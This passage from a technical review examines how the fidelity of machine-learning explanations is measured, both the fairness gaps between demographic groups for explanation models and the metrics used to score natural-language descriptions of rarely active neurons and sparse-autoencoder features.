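The two measures can differ a great deal. With two groups and accuracy as the metric, the maximum gap from the average, $\Delta$, equals the gap between the groups, $\Delta^{\text{group}}$, times the better-served group's share of the test set. When LIME explained the neural network on the income data, $\Delta$ was 6.9 percentage points and $\Delta^{\text{group}}$, the gap between the sexes, was 20.6. The ratio is one third, and women make up about a third of the data, so men must have been the worse-served group. The average is close to the fidelity for men mainly because most people in the data are men.

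This relationship does not hold for AUROC, because AUROC on the whole test set also depends on how men are ranked against women. For the decision tree that imitated the same network, one sex had an AUROC 0.8 points below the overall figure, although the AUROCs for the two sexes differed by only 0.6 points.

The choice of metric can even change which group is worst served. For that tree, the accuracy gaps (1.1 points from the average and 3.4 points between the sexes) are possible only if men were worse served. But Balagopalan and colleagues list the worst-served group as the minority sex, which is women. They don't say which metric they used for the list, but it was probably AUROC, since they also used AUROC for tuning.

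### Mean error and demographic parity

People sometimes study an explanation model to check whether the black box treats groups equally. One common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the gap calculated from an explanation model's predictions differs from the black box's gap by exactly the difference between the explanation model's mean errors in the two groups.

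The proof takes two steps. Let $\bar{B}_g$ and $\bar{E}_g$ be the average outputs of the black box and the explanation model in group $g$, and let $\bar{\epsilon}_g$ be the average of $E(x)-B(x)$ there. By definition, $\bar{E}_g = \bar{B}_g + \bar{\epsilon}_g$. Subtracting group 0 from group 1 gives

$$(\bar{E}_1-\bar{E}_0) - (\bar{B}_1-\bar{B}_0) = \bar{\epsilon}_1-\bar{\epsilon}_0$$

The left side is the change in the demographic parity gap, and the right side is the difference in mean error. Balagopalan and colleagues present this identity for explanation models that closely imitate the model they explain, but it holds for any two models.

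Positive and negative errors cancel in a mean, so two groups can have equal mean errors and still differ in fidelity by other measures. For LIME and the income network, mean error differed between the sexes by only 0.8 points. LIME therefore reproduced the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities almost exactly, but it matched the network's predicted class much less often for men than for women. Mean error suits an audit of demographic parity, but it is of little use to a man who wants to know whether the explanation of his own prediction is reliable.

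### Gaps that come from base rates alone

Different base rates alone can create a fidelity gap between groups. Suppose the broad model has the same recall and false positive rate in both groups as in the 1,000-case example, but the black box flags 4% of group A and 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4% | 30% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
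| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Precision | 38.5% | 86.5% |
| Share flagged by the explanation model | 7.8% | 26.0% |

By accuracy, group B is worse served by 5.2 points. By precision, group A is worse served by 48 points. With recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ the same in both groups, the accuracy gap is

$$\text{accuracy}_A - \text{accuracy}_B = (b_B-b_A)\,(1-f-r)$$

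where $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the base rates. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or the explanation model agrees with the black box equally often on both classes.

The demographic parity gap also shrinks. The black box flags group B at a rate 26 percentage points higher than group A, but the explanation model's rate is only 18.2 points higher. When recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$ are each the same in both groups, the explanation model's gap is the black box's gap multiplied by $r-f$, which is 0.70 here. An imperfect explanation model can therefore make a black box look fairer than it is without favouring either group.

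An explanation model that never flags anyone is a useful baseline. Its accuracy in each group is 1 minus the base rate, so its accuracy gap equals the black box's demographic parity gap. For the income network, always predicting a low income would give a gap of 16.1 points, and LIME's gap was larger, at 20.6. For the regression on reoffending, the baseline's gap would be 22.1 points, compared with 0.3 or less for LIME, the GAM and the tree, so those three reproduced most of the difference between the groups.

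Balagopalan and colleagues do not report recall, false positive rates or base rates for each group. Their accuracy gaps therefore combine differences in how well the explanation models imitate each class with differences in how common the classes are.

### Three metrics, three worst cases

SHAP had no gaps, by construction, when it used all the features. That leaves 24 combinations of data set, black box and explanation method. The three below have the largest mean gaps between groups by accuracy, AUROC and mean error respectively:

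| Data set, black box and explanation model | Accuracy gap | AUROC gap | Mean error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network, LIME | 20.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Intensive care, logistic regression, tree | 1.2 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Law school, neural network, tree | 7.4 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

An auditor who used only accuracy would single out LIME on the income data and probably approve the intensive-care tree. The tree would be the main concern if the auditor used AUROC instead.

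In the income result, LIME ranked people well, with an overall AUROC of 95.7%. But it put many men on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold, possibly because its scores were too close to the middle. People likely to be high earners, most of them men, would then fall below 0.5, while slightly inflated scores for low earners would keep the mean error near zero.

For the intensive-care tree, accuracy can differ only slightly between men and women. The logistic regression predicts death for 4% of patients, and the rates for men and women differ by only 1.4 points. Any explanation model at least as accurate as the constant model in both groups must therefore be roughly 95% to 100% accurate in each, which limits the gap to about 5 points. The tree could miss every predicted death among women and still have a small accuracy gap. The constant model's gap would be 1.4 points, slightly more than the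 tree's 1.2. AUROC has no such limit. The AUROC gap was larger than the accuracy gap in only five of the 24 combinations, four of them in the intensive-care data.

The 8.1-point gap is uncertain, however, because the test set has only about 85 predicted deaths. If half of these are women and half are men, the gap has a standard error of about 5 points by Hanley and McNeil's formula. Balagopalan and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, but it covers only variation between the five repetitions. The logistic regression's own accuracy on these data did not vary between repetitions, which suggests that all five used the same test patients.

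Their significance tests have a similar weakness. The tests checked whether gaps were above zero, using a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 5% level. But the mean gap is an average of absolute differences, so it can never be negative. If all five repetitions give a gap above zero, however small, the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. A significant result therefore shows little more than that the groups' fidelity was not identical.

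Using only some of the features makes SHAP and LIME explanations easier to read, but it also widened the fidelity gaps between groups. For global models, the gap varied with the number of features but showed no steady trend. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that their main results, which use all features, probably understate the gaps for users of shorter explanations.

### The law-school data with and without rebalancing

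The main law-school results come from black boxes trained on rebalanced data (half passing students, half failing). Balagopalan and colleagues also measured the gaps for black boxes trained on the original data.

| Black box and explanation model | Accuracy gap, rebalanced | Accuracy gap, original | AUROC gap, rebalanced | AUROC gap, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, LIME | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
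| Logistic regression, GAM | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Logistic regression, tree | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Neural network, LIME | 12.2 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Neural network, GAM | 7.3 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Neural network, tree | 7.4 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 21.7 |

For the tree that imitated the neural network, training the network on the original labels nearly halved the accuracy gap but almost quadrupled the AUROC gap. Whether rebalancing made the explanations fairer therefore depends on the metric.

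The AUROC gap may be so large because the test set contains few predicted failures. The test set is a tenth of the 20,427 records, or about 2,000 students. Black boxes trained on the original labels tended to predict failure for less than 1% of students, which is at most about 20 predicted failures across five racial groups, or an average of four per group. AUROC is undefined for a group with no predicted failures, and for a group with only one, it depends entirely on where the tree ranks that student.

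With so few cases, noise alone could produce a large gap. Suppose every group has four predicted failures and 400 predicted passes, and the tree's true AUROC is 0.9 in each group. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives each group's measured AUROC a standard error of about 10 points. Because the mean gap uses absolute differences, these errors do not cancel, and the expected gap is about 12 points even though the true gap is zero. The expected gap would be larger if the predicted failures were spread unevenly across groups.

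This explanation is an inference, because Balagopalan and colleagues do not publish the number of predicted failures in each group. The variation between repetitions is consistent with it. The tree's gap of 21.7 points had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the GAM's gap of 4.9 points had a standard deviation of 5.4. But a small number of predicted failures does not always lead to a large gap. LIME and the GAM ranked the logistic regression's predictions almost perfectly, so their AUROC gaps were close to zero.

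The same problem complicates an experiment with a fairer black box. Balagopalan and colleagues trained a neural network against an adversary, a second model that tried to guess each student's race from the network's predictions and the true labels. This lowered the network's demographic parity gap from 14 to 9 points. The accuracy gap of the tree that imitated the network fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, which Balagopalan and colleagues describe as a significant reduction, but the tree's AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

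The two networks also differ in their training labels, which were rebalanced for the ordinary network but not for the fairer one. When both were trained on the original labels, the fairer network had smaller gaps, with the accuracy gap falling from 3.9 to 0.8 points and the AUROC gap from 21.7 to 7.0. In the intensive-care data, where neither network had rebalanced labels, the fairer network reduced the tree's accuracy gap from 2.0 to 1.6 points but increased its AUROC gap from 3.0 to 4.1.

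### Attempts to close the gaps

Oversampling, which repeats randomly chosen records from the smaller group or class, did not remove the gaps. In the first check, the black boxes trained on equal numbers of records from each group. For LIME and the income network, the accuracy gap fell only slightly, from 20.6 to 19.1 points. The intensive-care tree's AUROC gap fell from 8.1 to 5.8 points. For the law-school tree that imitated the neural network, the accuracy gap grew to 9.1 points and the AUROC gap grew to 10.8.

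A second check was to balance the class labels in the training data of both the black boxes and the global explanation models. The law-school tree's AUROC gap stayed at 5.8. For the reoffending tree, the accuracy gap fell from 2.3 to 1.1 points and the AUROC gap from 1.0 to 0.6.

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that gaps persist across different degrees of imbalance. However, the checks changed only the training data, so they do not show that imbalance is unimportant. The groups in the test set could still have different base rates, and some could have very few predicted positives.

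Changing how the explanation models were trained had mixed results. For LIME, Balagopalan and colleagues used Just Train Twice, which fits a model, gives extra weight to the training examples it classified wrongly, and fits a second model. This reduced AUROC gaps for neural networks on three of the four data sets, but not on the reoffending data. Training trees on equal numbers of examples from each group did not consistently reduce gaps, and it substantially increased the gap for the intensive-care regression.

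Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether gaps arise because other features reveal a person's group. In the intensive-care data, they kept only ten features that carried almost no information about sex. The accuracy gaps for GAMs and trees fell to 0.6 points or less. But the tree that imitated the logistic regression had an AUROC gap of 6.6 points, even though its accuracy gap was 0.1 points. They attribute the AUROC gap to the low base rate of about 3%.

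They leave the effect of differing base rates between groups to future work. They do not examine combinations such as race and sex together, because the samples would have been too small, and they do not report any gaps in precision.

To estimate the practical harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, with an explanation. They took the officer's chance of deciding correctly with a good explanation from an earlier user study of beer reviews. It was 92.8% when the black box was right and 65% when it was wrong. They assumed that a poor explanation would lower the first figure to 90% but raise the second to 68%. They then varied the explanations' fidelity for each sex by up to 15 percentage points from an average of 85%.

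In the simulation, larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in decision accuracy. Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that more than 200 of about 60,000 applicants a year (about 0.3%) would receive a wrong decision because of the unfair explanations. This estimate follows directly from the assumed effect of a poor explanation. The simulation treats fidelity as the share of explanations that are good, which resembles accuracy but not AUROC, so an 8-point AUROC gap has no direct equivalent in it.

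### Other properties of the data

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues investigated which properties of a data set create fidelity gaps between groups. They simulated 20,000 people, each with a group, two features and a yes-or-no outcome, and varied one property at a time. The black boxes were a logistic regression and a neural network larger than the one in the earlier audit. LIME was the only explanation method. They published results only for accuracy, but reported that AUROC and mean error behaved similarly.

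| Property | What changed | Largest mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | The disadvantaged group's share of the training data, from 50% down to 5% | 1.6 |
| Covariate shift | How much of the disadvantaged group's range on one feature the training data covered, from 100% down to 20% | 4.5 |
| Concept shift | How differently the same feature affected the outcome in the two groups | 27.6 |
| Omitted variable | How strongly a feature hidden from the black box affected the outcome | 1.6 |

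All four maximum gaps came from the neural network. LIME's linear models can closely approximate a logistic regression in either group, so its fidelity gaps stayed small even when the regression predicted poorly for one group.

Groups did not receive worse explanations just because they were small. When the network was not given people's group, the fidelity gap between the groups was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. Covariate shift had a larger effect. With only 20% coverage, the gap was 0.8 points for a network that was not given the group and 4.5 points for one that was.

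Concept shift mattered far more, and here leaving the group out of the network's inputs made the gap larger. As the shift rose from moderate to high, the gap grew from 1.5 to 5.9 points for networks given the group as an input, and from 3.7 to 27.6 points for those without it. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that leaving out the attribute masks its importance. A more specific reason may be that the two features together almost completely identify the group in this simulation, so a network can still learn a separate rule for each group. Its output then bends sharply between the groups, and a linear explanation cannot fit that bend.

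The concept-shift experiment also changed the groups' base rates. If the noise term of 0.1 in the published formulas is a standard deviation, a black box that learned the true rule would put 59% of the advantaged group in the positive class at every setting. In the disadvantaged group, the share would fall from 38% at the low setting to 29% at the moderate and 10% at the high. Some of the 27.6 points could therefore come from base rates, and accuracy alone cannot show how much.

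Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the experiments on the income data, with men as the disadvantaged group because their incomes were harder to predict. Several results differed from those in the simulation, where hiding the group or a relevant feature had increased the gap. With equal numbers of men and women in training, hiding people's sex from the neural network reduced its gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points. (The paper's text gives 2.5 and 2.2 for this comparison, but those are gaps from the average.) Hiding nationality reduced the network's gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points. For two of the four black boxes, better coverage of men's working hours increased the gap.

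These figures agree with the earlier audit on the direction of the accuracy gap but not on its size. Both studies used LIME to explain a neural network on the income data, and in both, accuracy was lower for men, by 20.6 points in one and about 7 to 8 in the other. The studies used different networks, training samples and numbers of perturbed inputs (5,000 and 1,000). The size of a fidelity gap therefore depends on the whole set-up, and a single figure for "LIME on the income data" would be misleading.

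### Later audits

More recent audits study language models instead of tabular data, and most no longer measure agreement between an explanation model and a black box. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations of sentences about men and women, using six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on five language models. To measure faithfulness, they removed or partly masked the words that an explanation ranked as important and recorded how the model's predicted probability changed. They also measured how complex the explanations were and how much the explanations changed when the input changed slightly.

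Of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, metric and random seed, 72.4% had a statistically significant difference between the sexes. Every data set had more than 1,000 sentences per sex, so even slight differences can be significant. The share with at least a modest effect size is more informative, and it was 54.8%.

The result again depended on the metric. On sentences about gender stereotypes, 71.5% of tests that removed whole words showed a significant difference, compared with fewer than 20% of tests that partly masked words. On sentences that the models had to classify by gender, more than 95% of tests that partly masked words showed a difference, a higher share than for tests that removed whole words.

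Dhaini and colleagues still found differences between the sexes when they trained two models from scratch on pairs of sentences that were identical except for gendered words. They conclude that explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparity. However, the task was to classify gender, so every sentence about a woman belonged to one class and every sentence about a man to the other. The experiment therefore cannot separate a difference between the sexes from a difference between the two classes, even though the classes were the same size.

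*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) examined a later step, in which a language model turns SHAP values into a written explanation for the person affected. The study used five language models and four data sets on credit, employment and education, including the law-school data. All the explanations were for people with an unfavourable prediction, 100 per data set. Unlike the earlier audits, the study therefore compared people within one predicted class, so different base rates could not create a gap.

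There were still gaps in how faithfully the text reflected the SHAP values and the person's data. The language models made plausible but false statements about certain feature values, and those values were more common in some groups than in others. Using more faithful language models removed these gaps. Hiding attributes such as sex and race mostly removed differences in tone and in how much the text explained, but it didn't remove the gaps in faithfulness. The small number of people limits some comparisons. In the credit data, for example, only two of the 100 people were not foreign workers.

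Other work uses similar names for different quantities. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports an "explanation fairness gap" that measures whether explanations highlight the same words as human annotators. An explanation can match human reasoning and still misrepresent what the black box does. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model to justify a decision and then the opposite decision, and measures how much the two texts differ. This method requires no access to the model's internals, but it does not test whether either text would help someone predict the model's decisions.

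*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys more than 300 publications and proposes a stricter standard, under which people who are alike in every feature relevant to the task should receive explanations from the same distribution, whatever their group. By this standard, a difference in average fidelity is not enough to show unfairness, because the groups may contain different kinds of cases. Explanations can also be unfair when the averages are equal, since better explanations for some members of a group can offset worse ones for others.

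## Scoring explanations of rarely active neurons and features

The black box can also be a single unit in a network, either a neuron or a feature learned from many neurons. A unit outputs one number for each input, called its activation. Researchers explain units in words, such as "issues related to food safety". A description becomes an explanation model when a person or a language model uses it to predict which inputs activate the unit. Fidelity is how well these predictions match the unit's real activations, and the base rate is the share of inputs that activate the unit. For many units the base rate is 1 in 1,000 or less, so imbalance has much larger effects than in most tabular data.

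### How a description makes predictions

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual way to score an explanation. A language model reads sample documents that activate a neuron or feature to different degrees and writes a description of 10 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then sees only the description and new text, and predicts which tokens activate the neuron or feature. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A good description can therefore score badly if the model misreads it.

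A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The broad description "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, while the narrow description "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall.

Many of the units that researchers now describe come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Only a few features can be active at once, so most are nearly always inactive. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with 65,536 features, of which 128 are active at a time on average, so the average feature is active on about 1 input in 500. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu,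 2025) studies an SAE with about a million features, of which 107 are active per token, so the average feature is active on about 1 token in 10,000.

The base rate also depends on what counts as one input. A feature that is active on 1 token in 10,000 can be active somewhere in up to 1.3% of 128-token passages. Token-level and passage-level scores are therefore not comparable, even for the same feature and description.

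### Which side is the reference

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 published evaluation methods into one notation and compares 18 metrics. For each input, every method takes the unit's activation and a label for whether the description fits, then compares the activations with the labels across all inputs. The labels may come from human raters, an annotated data set, a model, or the prompts used to generate the inputs.

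Some metrics give a different score if the two lists are swapped. By default, Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activations as the reference and the labels as the prediction, which matches the definition of fidelity. They also test three metrics with these roles reversed and call those versions "inverse".

| Reference | Metrics |
|---|---|
| The unit's activations | Recall, precision, balanced accuracy, AUROC, AUPRC, weighted mutual information |
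| The description's labels | Inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUROC, inverse AUPRC, mean activation difference |
| No difference | Accuracy, F1, intersection over union, Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation, cosine similarity |

The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs that fit the description minus its average on the rest. The remaining two of the 18 metrics are the Pearson and Spearman correlations on a special sample of inputs.

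Recall and precision swap when the reference changes from the unit to the description, and papers have used the names both ways. In a common human test, raters see the inputs that activate a unit most and judge whether the description fits them. A 2015 paper calls the result precision, but with the unit as the reference it is recall. This test cannot detect a description that is too broad, because raters never see inactive inputs. Replacing the raters with a language model does not solve this problem. For example, *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o describe and score each feature from its top-activating contexts alone.

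For metrics that need two classes, an evaluator also has to decide how strong an activation must be to count as active. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fixed top share of activations, such as 5%, as active, so the evaluator sets the base rate directly. They choose that share separately for each metric on a small set of validation units.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues propose two checks. Both begin with the correct description of a unit and alter its labels:

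- The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

A good metric should give the altered labels a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1, then measure the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this share averages above 90% in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones that match their descriptions perfectly. The real units come from eight settings, including image classifiers and the language model GPT-2.

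| Metric | Missing labels noticed | Extra labels noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
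| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |

The table gives the results for real units. Only the first five metrics passed. The averages don't show some exceptions. For example, F1 detected missing labels for just 57% of the final-layer units in a network that recognises places.

Class imbalance explains most of the failures. In a data set of bird photographs where every concept appears in at least 5% of images, balanced accuracy and AUROC detected the extra labels for every unit of one network. In ImageNet, a photograph collection where each class makes up 0.1% of the images, balanced accuracy detected them for only 24% of a classifier's final-layer units, and AUROC for only 30%.

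Random labels are a crude model of a broad description, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real categories, replacing each ImageNet class with the next broader one in a dictionary hierarchy. The same five metrics did well. Balanced accuracy still failed, but it detected the change for 65% of units, compared with none when the extra labels were random. The broader categories are probably often more than twice as large as the classes they replace, which makes the error easier to detect.

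### Why a description that is twice too broad can look perfect

Suppose a unit is active on a share $b$ of inputs, and its description fits all of those inputs and an equal number of others. Recall is 1 and the false positive rate is $b/(1-b)$. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b}{b+b} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}}{1+\tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + 1 - \frac{b}{1-b}\right) = 1 - \frac{b}{2(1-b)}$$

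Precision and F1 do not depend on $b$ here, but balanced accuracy gets closer to 1 as the unit activates less often. The table shows how far each score falls below the perfect score of 1.

| Activation rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

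At an activation rate of 1 in 1,000, half of the description's positive predictions are wrong, but balanced accuracy is 0.9995. AUROC should be the same, because it equals balanced accuracy when the predictions are only yes or no. (Oikarinen and colleagues' simulation gives a slightly larger fall for AUROC, 0.0008.)

Balanced accuracy does fall, so with unlimited data it would still rank the correct description above the broad one. Whether the fall is large enough to count depends on the cut-off. For the ImageNet classifier, the fall caused by the extra labels was large enough for 23% of units with the usual cut-off of 0.001, but for 99.8% with a cut-off of 0.0001. Oikarinen and colleagues answer that no fixed cut-off would solve the problem, because the fall in balanced accuracy approaches zero as units activate more rarely, whereas the fall in F1 stays at one third.

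The size of the fall matters because test sets are small. The broad description has about a 0.1% chance of wrongly labelling a random inactive input. If an evaluator tests it on 64 such inputs, it has a 94% chance of labelling them all correctly and getting the same score as the correct description.

### Ranking descriptions of units with known concepts

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each metric gives correct descriptions higher scores. They used units whose concept is known, mostly in a network's final layer, where each unit stands for one class or word. They paired every unit with every candidate description, scored each pair, and measured how well the scores separated correct pairs from incorrect ones. With 1,000 units and 1,000 candidates, only 1 pair in 1,000 is correct.

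Their measure of separation is itself an AUPRC, but it is called the ranking score below because AUPRC is also one of the metrics being tested. The first column gives averages over 10 settings. The other two give results for a single image classifier, first with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and then with 400 broader categories added as both units and candidates.

| Metric | Average ranking score | ImageNet classes | Broader categories added |
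|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.8765 | 0.9998 | 0.9399 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.8666 | 0.9998 | 0.9037 |
| AUPRC | 0.8406 | 0.9989 | 0.8839 |
| F1 or intersection over union | 0.8140 | 0.9989 | 0.8759 |
| Precision | 0.8039 | 0.9989 | 0.8592 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.7979 | 0.9989 | 0.7463 |
| AUROC | 0.7652 | 0.9974 | 0.7139 |
| Accuracy | 0.7215 | 0.9989 | 0.7858 |
| Recall | 0.6722 | 0.9989 | 0.0832 |
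| Spearman correlation | 0.0853 | 0.0023 | 0.0125 |

Almost every metric identified the right candidate when the candidates were separate classes of equal size, but the results differed once the candidates included broader categories. A unit for one breed of dog has high recall for that breed, for "dog" and for "animal", so recall does not distinguish between them. A test in which every wrong candidate is unrelated to the right one would therefore make a weak metric look good.

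Spearman correlation did badly throughout. It replaces activations with their ranks, so its value depends almost entirely on the order of inputs on which the unit is barely active.

Pearson correlation had the highest average score but did not score highest in every setting. When the ImageNet labels came from a model instead of human annotators, AUPRC scored higher than correlation, by 0.987 to 0.974, and by 0.751 to 0.703 with the broader categories. Cosine similarity depends on the unit's average activation, which is a separate weakness. Adding 1 to every activation of the units in the bird data cut cosine similarity's ranking score from 0.90 to 0.04 and left every other metric unchanged.

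The ranking score pools pairs from all units, so a metric also ranks lower if its scores are on different scales for different units. Differing scales are a problem when comparing units, but not when choosing the best description for one unit. Oikarinen and colleagues add that hidden units may differ systematically from final-layer ones and that readers should not rely too strongly on this ranking.

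### Top-and-random sampling

A metric that passes both tests on all inputs can fail on a selected sample. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023). GPT-4 wrote descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A model then used each description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Because these predictions are slow and expensive, the study scored each description on a small sample of text, half from the neuron's strongest activations and half random.

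This "top-and-random" sampling avoids the undefined correlation that results when a purely random sample of a rare unit's inputs contains no activations. But it makes false positives hard to find, because only the random half can contain them.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the method with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. The share of real units for which Pearson correlation detected extra labels fell from 99.9% to 60.3%. Correlation's average ranking score fell from 0.8765 to 0.6606, below recall's.

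Simple arithmetic accounts for the failure. If a description is twice too broad, the chance that a random input is wrongly labelled equals the activation rate $b$. The chance that at least one of 25 random inputs is wrongly labelled is $1-(1-b)^{25}$. This matches the results for simulated units closely:

| Activation rate | Chance of sampling a wrong label | Trials in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
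| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If a unit is active on 1 input in 1,000, the evaluator has about a 1 in 40 chance of seeing any evidence that the description is too broad.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the GPT-4 descriptions and found high error rates even among those with the most confident scores. They computed F1 from precision on newly generated sentences and recall on existing text. Descriptions with very high top-and-random correlations had relatively low F1 scores. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to top-and-random sampling, which makes correlation behave more like recall. The two evaluations also used different text, so sampling may not explain the whole discrepancy.

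High scores were rare even under the more lenient top-and-random method. Neurons in one layer averaged 0.147, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the OpenAI study. OpenAI warned in its own summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text because they only describe a correlation.

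### Balanced test sets

Much of the later work on SAEs replaces token-by-token prediction with a simpler task called detection, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use to score descriptions at scale. A language model reads the description and several passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature is active. Including inactive passages makes false positives possible, which is an advance on tests that use only active ones. But evaluators usually include about as many inactive passages as active ones:

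- Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, use up to 64 active and 64 inactive examples per feature, and report balanced accuracy. Their active examples all come from the stronger half of the feature's activations.
- Wang, Yang and colleagues use four active and four inactive passages. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages that the description matches and the share of inactive ones that it rejects.
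- *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tests each description on 10 random sentences in which the feature is inactive.
- *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which studies image features, shows a model two images and asks which activates the feature more. The score is accuracy over five pairs per feature.

The harmonic mean gives 0 to a description that fits everything, while balanced accuracy would give it 50%. But the harmonic mean barely penalizes a description that fits twice as many inputs as it should, which would still score 0.9995 at an activation rate of 1 in 1,000. Choosing between two images resembles AUROC, which also compares inputs in pairs, and it has the same weakness if one image in each pair is chosen at random from those that don't activate the neuron.

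Balancing reduces the number of inputs that a person or a large model must be paid to check against a description. Computing a unit's activations is cheap by comparison, even on millions of inputs. If a unit is active on 1 in 1,000 inputs, a random sample would need about 64,000 inputs to include 64 active ones, while a balanced set would need only 128. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that human raters would give noisy labels if almost all the inputs they saw were inactive.

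Balancing also makes features comparable. An explanation model that always makes the same prediction scores 50% on every balanced set, whether the feature is active on 1 input in 100 or 1 in 100,000. On natural text, the same recall and false positive rate give lower precision and F1 for a rarer feature, so an SAE could look worse only because its features are active less often.

Accuracy on such tests is easy to misread without knowing the proportion of active examples in the test set. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 72% to 80% for standard SAEs trained on different layers of a small language model. On natural text with an activation rate of 1 in 1,000, an explanation model that always predicts "inactive" would score 99.9%.

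A score's name can also be misleading. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study 90 SAEs, comparing how well their features can be described and how well those features steer a model's output. They call their interpretability score the "average precision" of a language model's predictions, but their formula computes accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. If the predictions have 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, accuracy is 90% at any activation rate, while average precision is 0.86 on a balanced set and 0.008 at an activation rate of 1 in 1,000. The mislabeling does not change the paper's finding of a weak rank correlation (0.30) between interpretability and steering, but it would mislead a reader who compared the scores with a real AUPRC.

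### From a balanced set to natural text

An evaluator can estimate precision on natural text by combining the recall and false positive rate from a balanced set with the natural activation rate. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, precision on a balanced set is 90%. At an activation rate of 1 in 1,000, a million inputs include 1,000 active ones, and the description fits 900 of them. It also fits 10% of the 999,000 inactive inputs, or 99,900. Of the 100,800 inputs it fits, 900 are active, so precision is 0.9%. F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.02, while balanced accuracy stays at 90%.

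Weighting the sampled inputs is equivalent. In a balanced set for this feature, each inactive input gets 999 times the weight of each active one because it represents 999 times as many natural inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a metric can still pass the extra-labels test when evaluators oversample active inputs, if they correct for the sampling.

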